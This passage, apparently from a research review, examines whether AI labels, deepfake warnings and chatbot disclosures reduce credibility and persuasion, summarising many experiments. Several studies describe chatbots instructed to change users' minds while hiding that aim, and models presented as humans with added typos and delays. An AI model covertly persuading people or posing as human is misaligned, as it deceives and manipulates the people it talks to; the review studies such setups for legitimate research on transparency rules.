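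This result is much more precise than the one from the die-rolling experiment, which could not rule out that disclosure removed two-fifths of the advice's influence. Here, even the lower end of the interval would mean the label removed less than a fifth. By a rough calculation, the result would also pass an equivalence test with a limit of two points in either direction. However, the experiment had no group that read no message. People saw their earlier answer when they rated the proposal again, and being asked twice may itself lead some to change their rating. The message's own influence may therefore be smaller than 9.74 points, and the share of it that a label could have removed may be larger.

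The label also gave many readers new information. In the unlabelled group, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, by contrast, nearly everyone recognised the AI without a label. Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one). This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who doubted the label when asked but had not wondered about the author before. When the researchers excluded people who disbelieved the label, the AI label still made almost no difference compared with no label (−0.09 points). The human expert label's advantage over the AI label grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063).

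Most readers therefore noticed the label and believed it, and many learned something from it. But the label did not measurably reduce their trust in the message, so the argument that labels protect readers failed at its fourth step.

### Older readers and the word "expert"

Among participants above the median age, the message raised agreement by 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human expert label (−5.80 to −0.46). Compared with no label, the AI label reduced the message's effect on this group by 1.36 points, which was not significant (−4.01 to 1.29). The second comparison is more relevant to whether disclosure laws protect older people, because those laws add a label to text that had none.

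The age difference is weak evidence for other reasons too. The average participant was 40, so "older" probably includes many people in their forties. A direct test of whether the gap between the two labels grew with age was not significant (p = 0.073). The researchers also examined political party, education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI, but their statistical correction for the age result seems to cover only the two age groups. With so many comparisons, some differences will look large by chance. Republicans, for example, moved 4.70 points more with the AI label than without one, but this difference was not significant after correction.

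The wording of the label is a more serious limitation. Participants in the AI group read about an "expert" model, while the unlabelled group did not. The EU's icon reads only "AI + GENERATED". If the word "AI" lowered trust and the word "expert" raised it, the two effects could have cancelled out, and Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate them. The word "expert" is unlikely to explain the whole result, however, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a similar result for a plain AI label in live conversation.

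The participants were Americans on an online research panel in July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed in the more than two years since. The messages relied on facts and expert opinion, which the researchers think persuade people regardless of who presents them. A label might weaken a personal or emotional appeal more, especially one in which an AI imitates a human voice.

The researchers had corrected the errors in these messages, so readers who still trusted the messages were not making an obvious mistake. In this experiment, a label did little to weaken a reasonably accurate argument, but the researchers did not test whether a label helps people resist a false one.

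### Labels that lowered credibility

Earlier research found that AI labels make people more sceptical. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, run in 2023, Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true and half false, and ChatGPT had rewritten half of each kind. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how willing they would be to share them.

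Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 2.66 percentage points. Labelling it as false lowered them by 9.33 points, so people did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines. It also lowered the ratings of human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated.

The second experiment, in 2024, showed why. The researchers told some participants that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style. They told a second group it meant AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and a third group that it meant AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings only among readers given the third definition or no definition. Readers given no definition apparently assumed that AI had done everything.

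Neither experiment found that unlabelled headlines gained credibility when other headlines carried an AI label. This is evidence against AI labels producing an implied truth effect, at least in a short session with a few headlines.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a larger test using a single article, found that an AI label reduced credibility, but with limits. The study used a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024, so its results are more representative than those from volunteers on research websites. Participants read an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) on a page designed to look like BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

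| Outcome | Scale | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of the article | 5 points | −0.163 (p < 0.001) |
| Interest in learning more about basic income | 4 points | −0.096 (p < 0.01) |
| Support for basic income | 5 points | −0.022 (p = 0.616) |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | 5 points | −0.014 (p = 0.742) |

The confidence interval for the label's effect on support, calculated from the reported figures, is roughly −0.11 to 0.06, so the label probably lowered support by less than it lowered perceived accuracy. The label did not mention expertise, so this result also makes it less likely that the word "expert" alone explains why Gallegos and colleagues found no effect on people's views. But the British researchers asked about support only after people had read the article, and everyone read a version of it, so their result cannot show how much the article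 influenced people in the first place, and therefore how much influence a label could have reduced.

The label would probably lower perceived accuracy less today than it did then, if much of the loss came from readers' unfamiliarity with generative AI. A random half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in journalism. Among them, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 among the rest. More than half of the people who read the explanation had heard little or nothing about generative AI in the previous months, or weren't sure.

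### Why a lower rating need not change a view

A reader who knows that language models sometimes invent facts may reasonably rate an article as less accurate when told that an AI wrote it, even if she has found nothing wrong with it. But her view of basic income depends on what she already thinks about work and taxes, and on whether she finds the article's reasons convincing. The British article argued that basic income would help local economies because people would have more to spend. Someone who finds that plausible has little reason to change her mind on learning that ChatGPT made the point.

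The timing of the label may add to this difference. The British participants saw it at the end of the article, after taking in the argument. They could easily lower their rating of the article, but it would have taken more effort to work out which of their thoughts about basic income had come from it and discard them.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* suggests another explanation, which is that support for a policy reflects stable political beliefs that a single label is unlikely to shift. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which people's views were weak, and the messages did move those views, but the label still made no measurable difference. They also cite research by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who found that people's ratings of political messages do not necessarily match how much the messages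 persuade them.

Another possibility is that labels reduce persuasion as well as credibility, but by too little for these experiments to detect. Suppose an article raises support by 10 points out of 100, and a label reduces that increase to 9.5 points. An experiment like the one by Gallegos and colleagues would need about 15,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that half-point difference, and theirs had just over 500. A difference that small would hardly protect an individual reader, but Gallegos and colleagues point out that small effects can matter across a large population.

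Most experiments compare AI with human communicators rather than labelled with unlabelled text, so they give only indirect evidence about labels. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 such experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had similar effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people intended to do.

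### Headlines and full arguments

A headline makes a claim without giving reasons, so readers have to judge it mostly by its source and what they already know. Altay and Gilardi removed the names of the news outlets, so the AI label was one of the few clues left.

A full argument gives readers more to judge. The message about college athletes, for instance, cited a figure from the NCAA, a college sports association, that college sports brought in $18.9 billion in 2019. It also cited a study that put an average football player's market value at $178,000 a year, and quoted a former player who had become a television analyst. A reader who trusts these sources may not care who put them together. But language models can invent statistics and quotations, so an AI label gives a careful reader good reason to check them. None of the results suggest that the label made people doubt the evidence more.

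Other research also suggests that evidence can partly make up for an AI label. Altay and Gilardi describe a study by Toff and Simon in which people trusted news articles less when they carried an AI label, but the loss was much smaller when the articles listed their sources. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that Ji and Zhang found labelling health messages as AI-written made them less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset the loss.

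Length alone does not explain the difference, since the British participants read a full article and still rated it less accurate when it was labeled. The studies also measured different things. Altay and Gilardi asked people whether a claim was true and whether they would share it, not whether it had changed their view of a policy. A fairer test would put the same label on a headline and on a full argument for the same claim, then measure both credibility and persuasion.

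### Did a label make false posts more credible?

One experiment suggests that labels can do harm. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Journal of Science Communication), found that an AI label made accurate health posts less credible and false ones more credible, the opposite of what they had predicted.

The study recruited 536 people through Credamo, a Chinese online research panel, between March and May 2024, and kept 433 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each participant rated the credibility of eight posts from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had written the posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media site, on food safety and disease prevention. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that an official website had debunked. A random selection of the posts carried a red notice at the top: "Attention: The content was detected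 as being generated by AI".

The notice lowered the rating of accurate posts by 0.21 points and, on the most natural reading of the published coefficients, raised the rating of false posts by about 0.71. That increase is surprisingly large for one line of text. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, even a "False" label lowered ratings by only 0.56 points, on a longer scale.

The difference between accurate and false posts is far too large to be chance (F = 213.91), and it remained when Lin and Zhang allowed for differences between individual posts. The label was also randomly assigned, so it probably did affect these participants' ratings. It is less clear that people in general find falsehoods more believable when they carry an AI label.

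One reason for doubt is how Lin and Zhang chose the posts. They used a pretest with 50 people to select accurate posts with an average rating above 3.5 and false posts with an average between 1.5 and 2.5. If the label merely made people less sure of their judgement, they would have rated both sets closer to the middle of the scale, which would produce the same pattern without any special trust in AI-written falsehoods.

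Participants also knew that some of the eight posts were false, and most would have seen both labelled and unlabelled ones. They may have used the label as a clue to what the researchers wanted, which people scrolling through social media would have no reason to do. Eight posts on two topics are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Lin and Zhang do not mention registering their predictions and analysis in advance.

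One proposed explanation is that the label makes false posts seem objective, because people associate machines with objectivity, but makes accurate posts seem cold and poorly explained. Participants weren't told which posts were false, so this explanation also needs a reason why the same label would suggest objectivity on false posts and coldness on accurate ones.

The closest comparison does not support the result. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, used the same panel in April 2024 and analysed the answers of 800 people, who rated accurate and inaccurate health texts on seven-point scales. Half saw labels on every text and half saw none. Accurate texts scored 5.67 with the label and 5.68 without, and inaccurate texts scored 4.64 in both cases. The label's effect did not differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate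 texts for either perceived accuracy (p = 0.73) or credibility (p = 0.48).

The pattern appeared faintly in people's willingness to share, which the label lowered by about 0.18 points for accurate texts and raised by about 0.10 for inaccurate ones. Li and Yang also recruited the labelled group first and the unlabelled group afterwards, which is a weaker design than assigning people to both at the same time. Even so, they found almost no rise in the perceived accuracy of inaccurate texts, whereas a rise as large as the one Lin and Zhang found would be about one point on this scale.

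A small experiment by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, suggests the opposite. They had 81 people rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). False summaries scored 5.04 with a "Made with AI" banner and 6.28 without one, while true summaries scored 6.70 with the banner and 5.78 without. But the false summary with the banner was about quantum computing, and the false ones without it were about silk and matcha tea, so the difference in their scores could come from the topic.

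The claim that labels make falsehoods more credible therefore rests mainly on one set of eight posts. The evidence that labels can make accurate text less credible is stronger, because the British researchers also found this effect, as did Altay and Gilardi.

### Where a text came from and whether it is true

An AI label helps readers judge whether a text is true only if AI-written texts are false more or less often than other texts. Altay and Gilardi found no conclusive evidence that AI-made content is inherently more likely to be harmful. In their first experiment, people who saw no labels already rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones on a six-point scale. The AI label lowered both ratings by similar amounts, so it didn't help readers tell true headlines from false ones. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false content as false, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

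Zhang and colleagues tested a display that showed readers how many of a text's claims had support, for example "5/5", and named the sources. With this display, true summaries scored 8.08 and false ones 3.93, a much wider gap than with the AI banner. But the researchers had made sure the display was always correct. When they built a system to produce such scores automatically, it rated a correct answer above a false one only about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Reliable evidence about a text may help people judge it, but producing that evidence requires checking the text, which is much harder than adding an AI label.

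The EU does not require a label on AI-generated text that a human has reviewed, so a label is a slight sign that an article was not reviewed. But the label "AI + GENERATED" does not mention review, and publishers can also label articles they have checked.

A political campaign could meet the labelling requirement and still publish a false claim about an opponent's tax plan, as long as it labelled the claim as AI-written. If a staff member wrote the same claim, it would need no AI label. Photographs and recordings are different because people often treat them as evidence that something happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the claims the images implied.

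## Warnings on deepfakes and other AI-made media

A video that shows an official admitting to a bribe gives viewers reason to think he took one, because it appears to record a real confession. Learning that AI faked the video removes that reason, whereas a chatbot's arguments stay the same after it identifies itself as an AI. A label should therefore weaken a deepfake much more than a chatbot or a written message, and a viewer who fully believes the label should ignore the video.

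Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether deepfakes still influence people who have been warned about them. They made their own videos so that nobody could have seen them before. The first is a one-minute video that appears to show a fictional local official, John Carter, secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. They made it by swapping one actor's face for another's. In the second, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confesses to her followers that someone saw her eating meat. They used generative AI to produce it from a recording of an actor telling an unrelated story. They also filmed real versions of both scripts, and a control version of the first in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

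Some participants received no warning before the video. Others received a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific one that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Both warnings included a short explanation of what a deepfake is. After the video, participants rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", and gave their reasons.

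The three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants. The table shows how many of them judged the person guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake (experiment 1) | – | – | 53% |
| Bribe, deepfake (experiment 2) | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Bribe, real (experiment 2) | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake (experiment 3) | 88% | – | 56% |
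| Eating meat, real (experiment 3) | 83% | – | 79% |

With the control video, the figure was 12% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

The specific warning worked better than any label on policy messages or dishonest advice. In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was −0.29 after the control video, 2.14 after the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 after the deepfake with the specific warning. The deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without the warning and by 0.91 points with it, so the warning removed about three-fifths of the deepfake's influence. But each group had fewer than 50 people, and the 0.91-point increase has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way.

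The general warning lowered the rating almost as much, to 0.73, although it did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. It also lowered the rating for the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. It seems to have made people doubt recordings in general. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings.

### People who believed the warning

Many people who believed the warning still relied on the deepfake. Among those who had seen a warning and thought the video was a deepfake, 54% in the first experiment, 45% in the second and 50% in the third used its content to conclude that the person was guilty. Other viewers may have relied on the video because they did not believe the warning.

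These groups were small (52, 47 and 30 people) and probably included people who were far from certain, because the researchers counted anyone who answered "maybe", "probably" or "definitely" as thinking the video was fake. Someone who thinks a confession is only "maybe" fake has good reason to give it some weight.

Another difficulty is that participants judged an invented man from a fake video in a fictional story. Some may have treated his confession as part of the plot, as filmgoers do when they accept that a character committed a crime. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written reasons, but they cannot rule it out.

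A larger follow-up, again with fictional characters, also found that a warning removed only part of a deepfake's influence. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 people each in the UK. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman telling a podcast that she had seen a local politician driving the car. The warning was stronger than the earlier one because it added that the content was "likely to be false". People who saw both the warning and the deepfake still thought the politician guiltier than did people who watched no video.

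In the second of these experiments, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the influence the video had when the witness was respected and there was no warning. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests the warning alone removed about a third. The earlier figure of three-fifths may therefore be too high, or warnings may work better against a false confession than against a false accusation.

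By the same calculation, people who had seen the warning still thought the politician guiltier when the witness was a doctor. If the video was fake, the doctor had never accused anyone, so her reputation should not have mattered.

Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted even when viewers suspected that the footage was fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

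### The continued influence effect

Psychologists knew before deepfakes existed that false information can keep affecting people's reasoning after they learn it is false. They call this the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual way of studying it. People read 10 to 15 short statements about an event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, and a later one corrects it.

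*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* explains that measuring the continued influence of a corrected claim requires three groups. One group reads that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire and then reads a correction. Another reads the claim without the correction, and a third never reads the claim. All three then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. People who read the correction usually rely on the claim less than those who read it uncorrected, but more than those who never read it. The continued influence is the difference between the group that read the correction and the group that never read the claim. It appears even among people who remember the correction.

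*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes two main explanations for the effect. The first is that people store the claim and the correction separately in memory, so a question about the fire may bring back the claim without the correction. The second is that people build a mental account of events. If a correction removes the cause of the fire and offers no other, it leaves a gap in that account, and people may go on using the false cause to fill it. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* adds that corrections often repeat the false claim, which makes it more familiar and can make it seem truer.

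Knowing that a claim is false may therefore not be enough to stop it from influencing someone. She also has to remember that it is false when she makes a judgement, and she may need another explanation to replace it.

Spearing and colleagues think their participants used the deepfake to fill a gap in their account of what happened. That makes sense for the hit-and-run, since somebody drove the car and only the deepfake named a driver. The explanation fits John Carter's case less well, because there was nothing to explain until the video raised the idea of a bribe. Both teams also warned viewers before the video, so viewers could have left the false claim out of their account from the start. Memory may explain Carter's case better, since a man confessing on film is probably easier to recall than a line of text shown beforehand.

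*Did he or didn’t he?* describes mixed evidence on whether retracted accusations still affect people's impressions of the accused. One possible reason is that a retracted accusation keeps affecting impressions only when it fits what else people have heard about the person. If so, a warning might work better for a deepfake of a well-known politician saying something out of character than for one of a stranger like Carter.

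### Labels about origin and labels about harm

A "process" label tells people how an image was made, while a "harm" label warns them that it may mislead. The EU's "AI + GENERATED" icon, designed to help meet the legal duty to label deepfakes, is a process label.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had a small banner below the image. After a short unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the claim the image implied.

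The first experiment used wording modelled on platforms' labels and policy documents. A label stating that the media "was generated using artificial intelligence" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27, significantly more. A label saying that fact-checkers had found the post false lowered it by 0.23, but the difference from the AI label was not significant.

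The second experiment systematically combined the two kinds of label. The table shows the change in belief compared with no label, in standard deviations. The two figures for combined labels are as published, and the other three were calculated from the published averages.

| Origin given on the label | No harm warning | Warning that the image "could mislead people" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.21 |
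| Edited or digitally altered | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI | −0.23 | −0.34 |

On its own, the AI label lowered belief about as much as the harm warning did, although the label did not mention deception. Viewers apparently inferred that an AI-made picture of an event is poor evidence that the event happened.

However, the AI label did not significantly change people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all made people less willing to share. People also share posts because they find them funny or relevant, so someone who doubts a picture may still pass it on. An AI label might therefore protect the people who see it but do little to slow the picture's spread, especially if the label disappears when someone reposts a screenshot.

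The effects on belief were small, and Wittenberg and colleagues expect them to be even smaller in a real feed. Some participants said they had missed the banner at first, even with only one post to look at. In another study, *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed whether people thought a human had made the images, but not whether they thought the images were true.

### True claims with AI-made pictures

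All the posts in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues were misleading, so any drop in belief in them was an improvement. But people also use AI to illustrate true stories, and a process label applies to those pictures too.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. The posts covered every combination of true or false claims with human-made or AI-made images, and a quarter paired a true claim with a human-made image. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw "AI-Generated" labels, which in one group were wrong on a third of the posts.

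The labels slightly helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI-made images. People correctly judged these claims false 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But the labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-made images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). They seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false rather than as a reason to examine it.

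*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels on AI-made images lowered people's belief in political news posts and their willingness to share them, even when the posts were true.

Doubting a true claim after seeing such a label can be reasonable. If the picture was a reader's only reason to believe the claim, she should believe it less when she learns that the picture is synthetic. She makes a mistake if she doubts the claim despite having other good evidence, or if she concludes that the event did not happen. The experiments do not separate these cases. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found few real posts that used AI-made images to make true claims, so they rewrote the captions of posts that made false ones.

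### Pictures without a label

Labels on some AI images may lead people to trust the unlabeled ones. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026) with 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images, and judged whether the event in each picture had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label.

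The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labeled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlabeled images seemed more authentic when other images had labels, but only by 0.019, about a fifth as much. "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels worked equally well, but the text under "Misleading" also disclosed the use of AI, so this was not a clean comparison of process and harm labels.

The gain for unlabelled images is partly a benefit, because many of them were real. Real photographs gained 0.024, while unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether the two gains truly differ. Altay and Gilardi had found no such gain for headlines.

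Even a small gain in the perceived authenticity of unlabeled AI images could matter if platforms miss most of them. Suppose a feed contains 100 fakes and the platform labels 14, roughly Instagram's rate in the test by Indicator. The labels would lower the perceived authenticity of those 14 by about 1.3 points in total. If each of the other 86 gained 0.011, they would gain about 0.9 points together, and the labels would still make the fakes less believable overall. If each gained 0.019, the total would be 1.6 points, and the labels would make the fakes slightly more believable overall. The true gain may be smaller because half of the AI images in the experiment had labels, and people who rarely see a label may not draw any conclusion from its absence.

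*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two studies in which engagement fell when content carried an AI label, which could discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI.

Even if every AI image were labelled, genuine photographs could still be used to support false claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw AI labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. For example, an old photograph of a flood, presented as yesterday's, would correctly carry no AI label, and some viewers might take the missing label as a sign that the story is true.

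## Persuasive chatbots: disclosing identity and disclosing intent

A chatbot can say that it is an AI without saying that someone has set it up to change the user's mind. Intent disclosure means telling the user that too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of disclosure in one experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply.

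The researchers gave each of 1,500 UK adults one of 60 policy proposals. Participants answered three questions about the proposal, and their answers were combined into a score from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support). They then discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds and answered the same questions again. The chatbot argued for the proposal with facts and evidence, under instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone. The researchers took these instructions from an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had found them the most effective of their kind. They also chose proposals on which that study had found relatively large effects.

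One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card that carried the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and told them they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to wait ten seconds before continuing, and a banner above and below the messages repeated this disclosure throughout the chat.

The third group saw the same card with added text, which said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to tell them so. The card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the instructions word for word, and said that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions. The banner for this group repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The chatbot received no information about which card anyone had seen, so it could not adapt to the disclosure.

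The table shows the main results. Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade her, and of how.

| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average rise in support (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
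| Openly disagreed with the chatbot in a message | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label had no measurable effect on the chatbot's influence, but the intent disclosure cut it roughly in half. After adjusting for people's starting views, the researchers estimated that the intent disclosure lowered the rise in support by 6.77 points compared with no disclosure (confidence interval 4.36 to 9.19). That interval corresponds to a reduction of between about a third and three-quarters of the 12.6-point rise seen without disclosure.

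### What the equivalence test rules out

The half-point difference between the first two groups mostly reflects their slightly different starting views. Once those are taken into account, the AI label changed the rise in support by 0.06 points, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of 1.23 points.

Before collecting data, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided to treat an effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. This was about 0.15 standard deviations in their pilot study. An equivalence test checks separately whether the label could have lowered or increased the rise in support by 3.7 points. If the label really lowered it by that much, their estimate would be 3.76 points too high (about 3.1 standard errors), and if the label really increased it by that much, the estimate would be 3.64 points too low (about 3.0 standard errors).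 Chance would produce an error as large as the second less than twice in a thousand tries, and the first is even less likely, so the test rejects both possibilities.

The test rules out the label reducing the 12.6-point rise by more than 3.7 points, or about 29%. This limit is fairly generous, and the data support a tighter one. The 90% confidence interval for the label's effect runs from −1.97 to 2.08 points, and its lower end would be a reduction of about 16%.

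These percentages assume that the chatbot caused the whole rise. As with the written policy messages, there was no comparison group to show how far people would have moved without the chatbot, so the label could have removed a larger share of the chatbot's influence than these percentages suggest.

### When people already know

The argument for disclosure failed here at its third step because nearly everyone recognised the AI without a label. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so few had overlooked it.

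The result therefore shows that reminding people they are dealing with an AI has little effect. It doesn't show how people react when they first learn this, so it can't be extended to a voter who believes that a campaign volunteer is typing the replies.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that case. GPT-4o argued with 955 people, 506 of them about a conspiracy theory they believed and 449 about another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. Participants rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two rounds of messages with the model. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also had the model write in a more humanlike style for some people, and designed the chat window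 so that a human partner would seem plausible.

Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert made no significant difference, and neither did the model's style. If anything, the comparison probably favoured the human label, because an ordinary stranger might have persuaded people less than an "expert".

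Not everyone in the expert group believed the deception. In response to an open question at the end, 45% of this group wrote about their partner as a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The researchers also report that the data were about 500,000 times more likely under a simple statistical model without the label and the writing style than under one that included them. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger model also included every combination of the label, style and type of belief, and this kind of comparison penalises each added term.

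A more recent experiment with a similar design found that the source did matter. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in the United States and the UK who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued for three rounds against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. One group knew they were talking to an AI. Another group read that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this convincing. A control group instead talked to the model about their experiences with the fire department.

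Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 12.9 points among those who thought they were talking to a human. It rose by 0.8 points in the control group. The difference between the two labels was 5.9 points (2.6 to 9.2), so the AI label reduced the chatbot's influence by more than two-fifths.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, nearly a third of that group, but did not apply the same test to the AI group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. By a rough calculation, the gap would shrink to about 4 points if those 87 people had moved as far as the AI group did, and to less than 2 points if they had not moved at all.

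Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to help because they thought people would feel less judged by a machine and see it as more neutral. But participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. The researchers suggest that people care more about health than about the older conspiracy theories in earlier studies, and that people have become warier of chatbots. Their method could also have contributed, because they rewrote the model's replies to both groups in a blunter, more human tone, which may have put off people who expected an AI to be polite.

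The two experiments had conflicting results on whether a chatbot loses influence when people know that it is not human. If Ballot and colleagues are right, identity disclosure protects people who would otherwise think the chatbot is human, although it did little for those who already knew it wasn't. However, the chatbots in both experiments were correcting false beliefs, so the people who were less influenced ended up further from the truth.

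### Persuasion knowledge

The idea of persuasion knowledge comes from a 1994 paper by the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright. When a salesman compliments a customer on her taste, she may like him more and trust his recommendations. But if she recognises the compliment as a sales technique, she has a reason to be careful. She then treats what he says as an attempt to sell the product, even though she has learned nothing new about it.

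This theory explains why the two disclosures should work differently. "You are talking to an AI" doesn't suggest that anyone wants to change the user's mind, and most of the AI systems people use every day aren't trying to promote a cause. "This chatbot is trying to make you support this policy" gives the user reason to suspect that it chose its facts for that purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research on sponsored posts in which a disclosure changed people's responses when it revealed an intention they had not noticed, but had little effect when the intention was already obvious.

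Most of the researchers' measurements fit the theory. The intent disclosure raised persuasion knowledge by 0.71 points out of 7 compared with the AI label alone (d = 0.49), while the label itself did not raise it. People who saw the intent disclosure also reported looking harder for flaws and thinking of more counterarguments. They found the conversation more manipulative and felt about five points less warmly towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They were not significantly angrier, which suggests they were weighing the arguments more critically and not just reacting against being pushed.

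These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants gave them after rating the policy a second time. Someone who noticed that her opinion had barely changed might conclude that she had been arguing back. A higher score for persuasion knowledge may also show only that participants remembered the card, which said the chatbot would try to persuade them.

The chat messages are more convincing evidence, since people wrote them before they knew what the researchers would ask. About 15% of those who saw the intent disclosure used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", twice the share in either of the other groups. People who saw the intent disclosure also wrote slightly more messages on average than those who saw no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0). They stayed in the conversation and resisted, unlike the truck drivers who gave up on the freight platform's call. But the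 researchers required everyone to complete two rounds, so the experiment can't show how many people would have closed the window after reading the disclosure.

People who saw no disclosure already scored 4.6 out of 7 for persuasion knowledge, so many of them had noticed that the chatbot wanted to influence them. Yet the card halved the chatbot's influence. Vague awareness may not be enough, or may come too late in the conversation to help. The card also combined the chatbot's goal, its method and its instructions to hide the goal, so most of the effect may have come from something other than alerting people to the attempt to influence them.

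The instruction to hide the goal could well explain this loss of influence. People may accept that a campaign wants their support, but telling a chatbot to hide that aim looks dishonest. A chatbot that openly argued its case would have no such instruction to disclose, so disclosure might reduce its influence by much less than half. Testing this would require two more groups, one shown only the goal and one also told about the concealment.

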